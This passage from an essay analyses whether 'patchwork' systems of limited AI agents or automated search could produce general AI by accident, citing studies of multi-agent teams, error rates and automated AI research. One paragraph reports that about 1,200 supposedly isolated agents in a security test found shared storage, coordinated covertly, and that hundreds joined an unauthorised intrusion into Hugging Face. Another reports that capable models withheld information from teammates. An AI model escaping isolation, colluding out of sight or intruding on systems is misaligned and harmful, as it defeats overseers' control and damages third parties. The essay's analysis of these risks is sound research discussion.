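A further test suggests why joining is so difficult. The researchers retrained skills on two of the models alongside particular partner blocks, and typical accuracy in one call rose to 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on the other. They then replaced each partner with a different block that did the same job. Each replacement was at least 90% accurate alone, but accuracy for the pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The skills had apparently adapted to the particular numbers in their partners rather than to the operation those numbers performed.

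When the researchers trained one skill in a pair on eight examples of the combined task, the pair did better, but that skill then usually failed on most examples of its original task. Training it on the original task at the same time largely prevented this.

These results may not generalise far, because the largest model had seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the tasks were artificial. Two calls also use more computation than one, so the comparison is not quite equal. Some combinations did work, as the digit skills combined well with operations that the models already knew and that had appeared in the new skills' training. Most importantly, real agents usually store skills as written instructions or code. When the largest record-editing model used written instructions, its score with one call came within 10 percentage points of its score with two on 17 of 29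 pairs.

The experiment is discouraging for merging separately learned skills inside a single model, but fairly encouraging for a patchwork, because agents in a patchwork exchange explicit messages. In the two-call test, the second skill received a string of digits like those it had trained on, and it hardly mattered how the first skill had produced them.

### How errors multiply

Even with explicit intermediate results, a long chain still fails if any stage fails. LeCun's argument about long answers uses the same arithmetic, with pieces of text instead of stages. If six stages are each 90% reliable and fail independently, the chance that the whole chain works is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. For twenty stages it is about 12%. To make a six-stage chain 90% reliable, each stage would have to be right about 98.3% of the time.

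Checking changes this a great deal. Suppose each stage is right with probability p, and a checker examines its output, never rejects a correct one and catches a fraction c of the wrong ones. If the stage gets one retry after a rejection, its probability of ending up right is

p + (1 − p) × c × p

With a perfect checker and one retry, a stage's success rate rises from 90% to 99%, and the chain of six succeeds 94% of the time. A checker that catches only 80% of mistakes raises each stage to 97.2% and the chain to 84%. Unlimited retries would raise the chain only to about 88%, because the mistakes this checker misses still go through.

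It also helps to check early. If nobody can judge the work until the end, the only way to retry is to repeat the whole chain. Two complete attempts, each with a 53% chance of success, give a 78% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 94% when every stage is checked perfectly.

These figures assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If a stage fails because it misinterprets the task, it will probably do so again, and then retrying just costs money. This is one reason to give the second attempt to a different program. Watson's designers similarly ran many methods in parallel and kept many candidates until the end. Even so, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for only about 85% of clues, and later stages could not recover it for the rest.

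A patchwork of limited programs would be most reliable on tasks whose results are easy to check. A computer can run a program's tests or check a formal proof in moments. Checking whether a business plan is sensible is much harder, and a checker that could do so for any kind of work would already need much of the judgement that the patchwork was supposed to provide.

### When a team beats one agent

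*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether joining agents helps in practice. It was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same instructions, tools and computing budgets.

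The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time on average, and a team with an orchestrator succeeded 63.1% of the time. The patchwork example involves this kind of work, which suits a team because several agents can investigate different sources at once. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, however, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the various teams between 17.0% and 34.6%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team given the same task assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and it used up its budget on messages.

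Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to help when a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time, and to hurt above that. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested this rule on simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. Their teams had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an agent that advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. The 45% rule had predicted that the team would win two of the 12, but the team lost them by 13 and 22 percentage points.

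The result is partly due to flaws in this particular team. The orchestrator never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent deviated from about three quarters of the instructions it received to make changes. The result is therefore weaker evidence against teams in general, but it illustrates well what can go wrong when someone connects competent parts carelessly. All three agents used the same underlying model as the single agent that beat them.

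A better way of sharing information can reverse the result. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents post findings to a shared store, search it and cite earlier messages, without roles or an orchestrator. The search ranked messages higher if other agents had cited them, much as web search engines use links to rank pages. On a test of finding facts in a large collection of web pages, a small model's accuracy rose from 38.1% with one agent to 65.3% with sixteen.

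Some of this gain came from having more attempts, so the researchers separated the effects using teams of four. Four agents working independently got 38.0%. They got 46.8% when they could use the store but read only their own messages, and 55.1% when they could also read each other's. So about half the improvement came from communication. On another test, finding contradictions planted in software manuals, scores kept rising as teams grew to 128 agents, from 4.1% to 50.9%, while two other team designs never passed 7%. That test did not penalize wrong reports, which may have favoured large groups.

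This supports the claim that better coordination could improve a network quickly, since the model was the same throughout. But searching for facts and contradictions is easy to divide into separate pieces, while many other tasks are difficult mainly because they are hard to divide.

The quality of the agents also matters. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that only models above a certain level of performance can run an effective team. Even models above that level do not necessarily cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, OpenAI's o3 model reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, although both had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Several capable models withheld information from the others even though sharing it would not have disadvantaged them.

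These findings leave fairly little room for patchwork AGI. The agents must be good enough to coordinate, but none can become generally intelligent on its own before the group does. If one did, joining agents would instead be a way to go beyond human-level AI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Better models won't necessarily rule out patchwork AGI, because there will always be harder tasks on which single agents do badly and teams might help. So far, though, most progress seems to have come from better individual agents. Imas and colleagues cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

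### What joining needs besides good parts

The parts need a common format for passing on their results, as Watson's scorers and the two-call test both had. The system also needs a way to divide up the task, catch mistakes and keep track of what the parts have already established. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that a coordination layer is the main thing language models lack. It would select relevant knowledge, check whether the reasoning supports the answer, remember earlier commitments and decide when to assert, revise or refuse. His experiments concern judgements about cause and effect and models' tendency to give in to users, so they are limited evidence for such a broad claim. But the failures of teams of capable models suggest that he is right to treat coordination as a separate problem.

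Dividing up the task may be the hardest of these jobs. For a familiar task, someone can write the division down in advance, as in the financial report. For an unfamiliar one, the orchestrator has to work out which smaller tasks would solve it and recognise when the plan is failing. An orchestrator that could do this for nearly any task would be close to generally intelligent itself, and the other agents would be more like its tools. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives some support to this worry. Teams of small models could beat much larger single models, but their performance depended much more on the orchestrator than on the agents under it.

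The best answer is that organising work takes less knowledge than doing it. A director can run a hospital without being able to perform every operation or repair the scanner, and nobody has to understand a whole market for it to work. A network of programs could also fill some of its own gaps, since agents that write software can make missing tools, much as Drexler imagined. Whether this would cover most of what people can do is unknown, because experiments so far have tested only a few kinds of task at a time.

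People with no interest in general intelligence could build much of what is needed to join limited programs. Companies develop shared protocols so that their products work together, and orchestrators so that customers don't pay for an expensive model when a cheap one will do. Programmers write automatic tests to catch bugs. The web had links and search before Qi and colleagues borrowed the idea for their agents. Customers in a market for agents would also keep using the arrangements that complete their tasks and drop many of those that don't. This is closer to selecting for general ability than anything a routing algorithm does, although customers would mostly reward performance on tasks they already have.

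AI agents have already coordinated without anyone planning it. Imas and colleagues describe a security test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared storage area and turned it into a message board. They exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the agents were already capable, an unintended means of communication was enough for them to coordinate. Communicating did not lead them to check their beliefs, since the messages centred on false beliefs they shared about how the test would grade them. The programs in an accidental patchwork could easily do the same, acting together on a large scale long before the whole was reliable enough to count as generally intelligent.

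## How likely is an untargeted combination to work?

People who call an accidental strong AI unlikely rarely estimate the probability, which depends mostly on what fraction of combinations would work and how many people try them.

Suppose there are 100 language methods, and a system is a chain of five different ones in a particular order. There are 100 choices for the first place, 99 for the second and so on, so the number of possible chains is

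100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 ≈ 9 billion

Let p be the fraction of chains that would be a strong AI, and suppose people try N chains at random. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − exp(−Np)

If one chain in a billion works, the chances are:

| Chains tried | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 9.5% |
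| 1 billion | 63% |
| 3 billion | 95% |

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows p. If language methods lack something essential, p is zero and no number of tries will help. If p is one in a trillion, a billion tries give a 0.1% chance of success.

Also, researchers combine methods that they have some reason to think will work together, which should make p higher than it would be for random combinations. But they read the same papers and copy one another, so they try fewer different combinations than there are projects.

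A test also has to detect any success. If one chain in a billion is a strong AI, a billion random tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one, but the chance of finding one falls to 9.5% if the test catches only one success in ten. If the test also passes one useless chain in a thousand by luck, a billion tries produce about a million false successes and, on average, one real success.

### How rare working programs are

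The closest thing to a measurement of p comes from a much easier problem. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) had a computer search for programs that could learn from examples. Each candidate had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from mistakes. Candidates were built from a set of 65 operations of the kind people learn by high school, such as multiplying a list of numbers by another number.

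In one test, a program had to learn a linear rule, where the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs. A few instructions are enough for this, yet only about one in 10 million randomly generated programs did better than a standard method written by hand. The researchers had already made success more likely by removing unnecessary operations and fixing each program's length to match a known solution. They report that good programs can be as rare as one in a trillion for some trivial tasks.

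A search can still succeed at such odds if each test is fast. The system could test up to 10,000 programs a second on one processor core. At that speed, it would take about 17 minutes on average to find a one-in-10-million program, and about three years to find a one-in-a-trillion program. These times depend on testing each program in a ten-thousandth of a second, and nobody can test for general intelligence that quickly.

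When the researchers made the rule nonlinear, random search found nothing. They then used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly picked a few programs from a population, copied the best one with a random change and discarded the oldest program. It rediscovered a small neural network and the standard way of training it. Evolution had been only five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, but its advantage grew with difficulty because it could build on partial solutions, much as the ten genes are easier to collect one at a time.

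The formula above therefore underestimates the chance of success for a search that keeps its partial successes, but only where partial successes score better than failures. In a larger experiment with fewer restrictions, the best evolved program was 84.1% accurate at telling pairs of image types apart, compared with 82.2% for a simple human-designed neural network. This was impressive for a program built from school mathematics, but well short of the best image systems even in 2020.

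### How often informed changes help

Researchers usually start from something that already works, which greatly improves their odds. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested many of the changes proposed to the transformer since 2017. They built all the versions in the same software, trained them with the same settings and compared them on several language tasks.

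Most of the changes gave no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were small adjustments, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had used the same software. To check their versions, the researchers wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the new version was right. Some techniques might still have done better with different settings, but when the researchers tried 25 variations of one disappointing design, nearly all still did worse than the ordinary transformer.

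Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, reported that about five of the more than 40 modifications in the 2021 study were meaningful improvements. They then compared an ordinary transformer of 1.2 billion parameters with 19 modified versions, most based on newer ideas. Six scored higher, six scored lower and seven showed no clear difference.

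With 19 comparisons, the usual statistical threshold gives about a 62% chance of at least one false success. Only two of the six improvements passed a stricter threshold. One of them repeatedly failed to train at 3 billion parameters with the same settings. The other raised the average score by 0.9 percentage points at the smaller size, where the worst change lowered it by 16 points.

Some of the versions combined two changes. QK-Norm, which rescales numbers that determine how much one word affects another in the transformer, added 0.5 points on its own. Selective Attention, which helps the model ignore distracting words, added 0.4. Together they added only 0.2. These differences are close to the random variation between training runs, but they are no evidence that separate improvements add up.

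At the larger size, the best version was a different combination, QK-Norm with a small change called GeGLU. It gained 1.7 points, although it had shown no clear benefit at the smaller size. Each version had only one run at the larger size, so the exact ranking may be luck. Still, a researcher who kept only the clear winners from the small test would have dropped this combination.

Larger tests take a lot of computing power. Each training run at the smaller size used eight AI chips for about 16 hours. A billion such runs would occupy a million chips for almost 15 years. Even then, models of that size would be far too small to show whether a design could lead to strong AI.

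### Propose, test, keep, vary

Automated search is a way to try more combinations without choosing them blindly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a well-known example, which uses language models to write and improve programs. It works roughly like this:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and a way to score the results.
2. Language models read some of the best programs so far and propose changes.
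3. The system runs each new program and scores it.
4. It stores the results and selects programs to vary in the next round.

This is very different from random search, because the language models were trained on a great deal of existing code and propose changes that are at least plausible.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the general record had been 49 since 1969, and AlphaEvolve reduced it to 48. It did so by making 15 changes to a program that searches for such methods. It could keep each change that improved the score, so it did not have to find all 15 at once.

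The practical gains were also useful but specific. A new scheduling rule recovered, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A faster way to do one important calculation cut the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1%. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

Choosing the goal can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Someone who created strong AI by accident would not have done this work for general intelligence, and it is unclear what they would have had the system score.

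### Merging finished models

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, used evolutionary search to recombine language models more literally. Two models with the same layout have corresponding parameters, so engineers can average those parameters to make a third model. If a parameter is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other, an equal mixture gives 0.4. The search varies how much each model contributes, tests the mixtures and keeps the better ones. It can also build a new model by stacking layers from different models, without changing their parameters.

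Sakana AI wanted a model that could do mathematics in Japanese, so it combined a Japanese language model with two models good at mathematics. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), the best mixture averaged 70.5 on nine Japanese tests, while the best of the three original models averaged about 66. The mixture scored 50.0 on one test where none of the originals scored above 38.8.

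Separately trained abilities can therefore work together inside one model, although models failed to combine skills in other experiments. But the result depended heavily on how the engineers joined the models. The model made by stacking layers averaged 53.2 on the same tests, worse than all three originals. The successful merger also started with models that could already do most of what the engineers wanted.

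### Searching for better AI designs

By 2026, similar systems were searching for improvements to AI itself. The broadest is probably *ASI-Evolve* (2026), from researchers in Shanghai, which covers model design, the choice of training data and the training method. The design search aimed to improve linear attention, a less compute-intensive substitute for the part of a transformer that mixes information between words.

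*ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the design system, which it calls ASI-Arch, tried 1,773 designs, of which 1,350 passed the first screening. About 150 went on to larger tests, and 105 of those gave improved results. The researchers tested five of the 105 at a still larger size. The best design raised the average score of its starting point, DeltaNet, by 0.97 percentage points. Mamba2, a strong human-made design, had improved on DeltaNet by 0.34 points. Many of the best designs used the same kind of recombination, joining several ways of processing information and choosing between them according to the input.

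The other searches produced larger gains. Better selection of training data raised average scores by 3.96 points. New reinforcement learning methods beat a standard one by up to 12.5 points on a test of competition mathematics.

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent search by 16 AI agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They gave each agent a different scientific background, such as dynamical systems or the statistics of noisy signals. In each of 80 rounds, one agent proposed a change and two reviewers criticised it. If the change passed, another agent wrote the code, and the system trained and scored a small model. The best design added a second, simpler memory to the one in the original. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat the original in every category tested.

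Every one of these systems had a goal and a score. Liu and colleagues combined measures of text prediction, common-sense reasoning and finding information in a long passage. When they used text prediction alone, the search found improvements that carried over less reliably to the other tasks. In New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, Xu Weixian, one of the ASI-Evolve researchers, said that they "don't pursue 'blind evolution'", because people always propose the purpose and the core ideas.

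Two smaller examples suggest how often guided changes succeed. Znews' *Thử nghiệm gây chấn động giới AI* describes an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, left an agent for two days to improve the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes, which made training a larger model 11% more efficient. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of nine agents ran 75 experiments on a similar task and found seven improvements. More than half the total gain came from adjusting the model's parameters about twice as often during training, which is ordinary tuning rather than a new idea about intelligence.

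| What people or programs tried | What counted as success | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs (Real and colleagues) | Learning a linear rule better than a hand-written method | 1 in 10 million |
| Published transformer changes (Narang and colleagues) | A meaningful improvement | 1 in 8 |
| Newer transformer changes (Zhao, Lu and colleagues) | Passing a strict statistical threshold | 1 in 10 |
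| Linear attention designs (ASI-Arch) | Better results in the larger tests | 1 in 17 |
| Changes to training (Karpathy) | More efficient training | 1 in 35 |
| Changes to training (*AutoScientists*) | Better text prediction | 1 in 11 |

None of these rates is a good estimate of p, because the first is for a task much easier than general intelligence and the others are for small improvements to models that already worked. They show how much a good starting point and informed guesses can help. If strong AI is a series of small improvements away from current models, and each improvement raises some score that people already use, a search could reach it without any very improbable step. If strong AI requires several new parts that are useless until they are all present, the high success rates in the table are weak evidence about whether a search would find it.

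One test suggests that larger steps are still difficult for automated researchers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented and the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early result covers only one target technique, so it doesn't show how agents would do on others.

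### What more researchers do to the odds

The independent researcher Alexey Turchin makes the most direct argument that these odds improve with time. Yudkowsky had suggested that AI might depend on one crucial idea, which would make its arrival unpredictable. Turchin replies in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021) that if such ideas come to researchers at random, the chance that someone has the right one grows with the number of researchers.

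He estimates this number has been growing about tenfold every decade. At that rate, researchers would do as much work in the next 14 years as a field of constant size would do in a century, which agrees with his estimate of 10 to 15 years. He also says the number doubles about every 2.2 years, but tenfold growth in a decade means doubling about every three years. The faster rate would shorten the 14 years to about 11, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument much.

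Turchin himself cautions that adding researchers brings diminishing returns, because nobody can read all the new papers or test all the ideas in them. He notes that most ideas then being tested in deep learning had been well known since at least the 1990s, when computers were too weak to try them properly. He also mentions the "bitter lesson", the view that AI progress comes more from computing power than from clever ideas. If that is right, the number of researchers matters less than the number and size of the experiments they can run.

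His argument works best for ideas that are easy to test and that different people are likely to think of independently. It is weaker if everyone has learned the same methods from the same textbooks, because a thousand researchers with the same idea are not much more likely to find a combination that works than one researcher is.

AI agents make both points more important. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 agent workdays for every eight hours of human work. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October, the average researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar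 day, 11 times as many as in May.

Suppose agents eventually let people try 100 million combinations instead of a million. With p at one in a billion, the chance of success rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. But agent workdays can't be counted as tries, because much of the work is writing code or watching training runs, and every serious experiment still needs computing power. If nine in ten of the extra tries repeat combinations that agents have already tested, the chance of success is only about 1%.

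Repetition is a problem when agents search for methods. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents turned a raw language model into a general assistant in 104 hours, for about $12,000. The assistant scored 67.3 on a set of tests, slightly above the 66.5 scored by the finished version from the company that made the model. But the four agents were copies of one model, and they settled on the same recipe early and tested few alternatives. Liu and colleagues found that giving agents different scientific backgrounds helped, and that without those backgrounds the search stopped improving early.

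Agents can also combine earlier discoveries faster than people could. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a set of nine research tasks on making language models more efficient, reports that discoveries from one search can be starting points for another, and that a program combining selected discoveries can produce a better model. This is fairly pure recombination, though researchers had scored the parts before they were combined.

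At OpenAI, people still choose most of the research directions. Researchers on the main text-prediction stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with all of that stage's central ideas, although AI helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. The extra experiments therefore mostly help a company that already wants more general AI, so strong AI resulting from them would not be unintended.

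Cheap experiments also help companies with narrower goals. Tobias Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, used Karpathy's method on a model based on the company's internal data. He reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments overnight. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). If thousands of companies run searches like these, people who are not looking for strong AI could make a very large number of attempts. But such a search would keep a generally intelligent model only if the model was big enough to have general intelligence and that ability improved the company's score.

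## Was today's language-based AI an accident?

Researchers have already recombined language methods once and produced something far more general than they started with. This began in 2014 with a fix to a translation program, and by 2026 it had led to agents that help carry out research. The researchers recorded their aims and what surprised them, so we can check each step for accidents instead of guessing at probabilities.

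### A repair to translation networks

Traditional automatic translators consisted of many small components, which engineers tuned separately. Around 2013, researchers began training a single neural network to do the whole job. The network read a sentence word by word, compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list. Because a fifty-word sentence had to fit into a list no longer than the one used for a five-word sentence, the network translated long sentences poorly.

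Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this bottleneck with a method now known as attention. Their network keeps a separate list of numbers for every word of the original sentence. Before writing each word of the translation, it gives every original word a relevance score e, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the lists in those proportions:

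weight of word j = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

If three words score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The network learns to score words during training, along with everything else. When it translates "the man" into French, it can use both words together, which helps because the following noun determines whether "the" becomes "le", "la", "les" or "l'".

The usual score for automatic translation, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the output matches translations by people. Attention raised the network's score for English to French from 17.82 to 26.75, while Moses, a traditional translator, scored 33.30 on the same test. With longer training, the new network scored slightly higher than Moses, but only on sentences whose words were all in its vocabulary. So in 2014 attention had improved a kind of translator that was not yet the best available.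 Bahdanau and colleagues were trying to improve translation, not to build anything more general.

### The transformer

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) kept attention and the division between a part that reads and a part that writes, but dropped recurrence, the practice of processing one word after another. A recurrent network takes fifty steps to read fifty words and can't start one step before finishing the previous one. Their network, the transformer, connects any two words directly and handles all fifty at once, so it makes much better use of chips that do many calculations at the same time.

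They also made each layer do several attention calculations side by side, so the model can track different relations between words. And they added a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position, because a network that processes all the words at once could not otherwise distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

Another small change was dividing by 8. The transformer gets a relevance score by multiplying two lists of 64 numbers, item by item, and adding up the results. If the numbers are typically about 1 in size, the scores are typically about 8. A word that scores 8 more than another gets about 3,000 times as much weight, so the lower-scoring word has almost no effect. The researchers suspected that such large scores made training difficult, so they divided every score by 8, the square root of 64. This reduces the ratio in the example to about 2.7.

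Much of the work was informed trial and error. According to the paper, one team member "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants". Using one attention calculation per layer instead of eight lowered the translation score by 0.9 points, while replacing the position patterns with learned ones made almost no difference.

The finished model scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, over 2 points better than any earlier system. On English-to-French translation it scored 41.8 according to the paper's abstract, though the results section gives 41.0. Training took three and a half days on eight graphics chips, much less computation than the best earlier systems needed.

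The team mainly wanted better and faster translation, but they were already interested in other uses for the transformer. They tested it on working out the grammar of English sentences, where it did surprisingly well with little adjustment, and they planned to try images, audio and video. But they were thinking of one design that people could train separately for each job. OpenAI was the first to pursue on a large scale a single trained model that could do many jobs.

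### A neuron for opinions

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) describe an OpenAI network that learned to track the tone of Amazon reviews, though they had trained it only to predict the next character. This wasn't pure luck, because they were looking for that result. They wanted to know whether prediction could teach a network to represent opinions, and they chose 82 million product reviews as training text because reviews are full of opinions.

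They didn't expect it to work so neatly. They trained a simple program to classify reviews from the activity of the network's 4,096 artificial neurons, and noticed that it used very few of them. One neuron alone was enough to classify 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096. When the researchers fixed that neuron at a positive value, the network wrote enthusiastic reviews of hammocks and trousers.

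In *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's team wrote that they were "very surprised" by their result, though they had been exploring whether good representations would appear "as a side effect of language modeling". They found the reasons for it "more mysterious than clear". The team was therefore looking for this kind of result, but it was at least partly unforeseen.

The neuron itself may have been less important than it seemed. Donnelly and Roegiest (2025), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that removing it hardly affected the classification of reviews and sometimes improved it. A classifier that used 100 random neurons did better than one that used this neuron. Information about tone was apparently spread more widely through the network than the neuron's discoverers first thought. This doesn't weaken the claim that the network had learned about opinions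 by predicting text.

The network did less well on long documents and on text unlike product reviews. Still, OpenAI suggested that this kind of learning might be a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next. Within two years, its researchers were testing that idea on a much wider range of text.

### GPT-2 and tasks that the web already demonstrates

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. The company's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) makes the model's abilities sound accidental by stressing that it was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, yet could do some translation, summarising and question answering.

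The technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, gives a different impression. Radford, Wu and colleagues complained that existing AI systems were "narrow experts" and wrote that they wanted more general systems that could do many tasks without a special set of examples for each. They had also noticed a hint of this in earlier work, where a model trained to write Wikipedia articles had learned to translate names between languages.

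They reasoned that the web already contains demonstrations of tasks. For example, someone writes that he is not the cleverest man in the world, but as they say in French, "Je ne suis pas un imbecile", and then adds the English in brackets. A model that predicts the bracketed words well has learned a little translation. They speculated that a large enough model would pick up many such tasks, and trained models of four sizes to test this.

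For training text, they collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and that other users had approved of. They then tested the largest model on tasks for which it had received no special training:

| Task | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 | People: 89 |
| Translating French into English (BLEU) | 11.5 | Best system that had learned without translated examples: 33.5 |
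| Answering factual questions | 4.1% | Systems that could search for answers: 30% to 50% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 70.7% | Previous best: about 7 points lower |

The model was barely better at summarising news than a program that picked three sentences at random. But it had evidently learned that people on the internet write "TL;DR" before a summary, because its score fell by 6.4 points when the researchers left out that hint.

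The team had predicted that the model would learn tasks from ordinary text, but the translation result surprised them because they had deliberately removed pages that were not in English. When they checked, they found only about 10 megabytes of French, roughly a five-hundredth of what similar research normally used. The model had needed fewer examples for this task than they expected.

### GPT-3 as a deliberate test of size

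GPT-2 was too weak to be useful for most of these tasks. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a much larger model would be better at learning a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. For example, if the input contains three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model should continue with the French for the fourth. Prediction had improved smoothly as models grew, so they reasoned that this ability might improve too. To find out, they trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type.

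With examples in its input, GPT-3 got all of the test's two-digit additions right, 80.2% of the three-digit ones, about 25% of the four-digit ones and 10% of the five-digit ones. The next largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit additions right and less than 10% of the three-digit ones. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so memorization can't explain most of the correct answers. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1.

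Some of the other tasks were artificial enough that they probably weren't in the model's training data. In one, it had to recover a word with a random space or punctuation mark between each pair of letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded about two thirds of the time with examples and 8% of the time without. This is some evidence that it learned the task from the examples, which is relevant because general intelligence includes learning unfamiliar tasks. But neither GPT-3 nor any smaller model in the study could reliably do even a simple task like turning "stcejbo" back into "objects". This may be partly because these models receive text in pieces that are often whole words, rather than individual letters.

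People outside the company were surprised by how well scaling up had worked. Gwern Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that many had expected diminishing returns and that the results surprised him too. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a workshop on GPT-3, reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities emerged merely from making the model and its training data bigger.

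Ilya Sutskever went further in The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020), saying that GPT-3 had a capability "no one thought possible". That seems exaggerated, since he had co-written a paper that called it plausible and described an expensive experiment to test it.

### Programs nobody had planned

GPT-3's ability to write computer code was more plausibly an accident. The New York Times reported that it surprised even GPT-3's designers. Jordan Singer, a product designer, gave GPT-3 a few descriptions of phone apps along with the matching code for a design tool. GPT-3 could then write code for a new app from a description, and the code usually needed only a small correction.

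In *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, Matuschak cites a report in which Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, recalls that the team had not anticipated GPT-3's abilities in Italian or in the programming language Python. After the model's release, they learned from a user's tweet that it could build websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that some of a model's abilities are discovered only after a million people have started using it.

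Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 new programming problems for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Some were about as hard as simple interview questions. Each required a short Python program, and a computer ran tests to see whether it worked. GPT-3, which had learned to program by accident, solved none of them. Codex, a much smaller model that OpenAI had trained on 159 gigabytes of Python, solved 28.8% at the first attempt.

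OpenAI learned from GPT-3 that a language model could write programs at all, which nobody had planned. Getting a model to write working programs fairly often took deliberate training on code.

Chen and colleagues also tried training on code from scratch instead of starting with a GPT-3 model. To their surprise, the final result was no worse, though the models that started from GPT-3 learned faster. The accident had led them to work on code, but it apparently contributed little to Codex's final abilities.

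### Reasoning in writing

People also discovered abilities in finished models by changing how they asked questions. Suppose a train has 48 passengers, a quarter of them get off and 9 people get on. A model that has to answer at once must do the whole calculation before writing its first word. A model asked to show its steps can first write that 12 people get off and 36 remain, then add 9 to the 36 to reach 45.

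A later edition of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes two ways to bring this about, both from 2022. One is to include examples with worked reasoning in the input. The other is to add "Let's think step by step" before the answer. Matuschak points out that this discovery came long after GPT-3's development. Someone had to try the right sentence, but no new network or training was needed.

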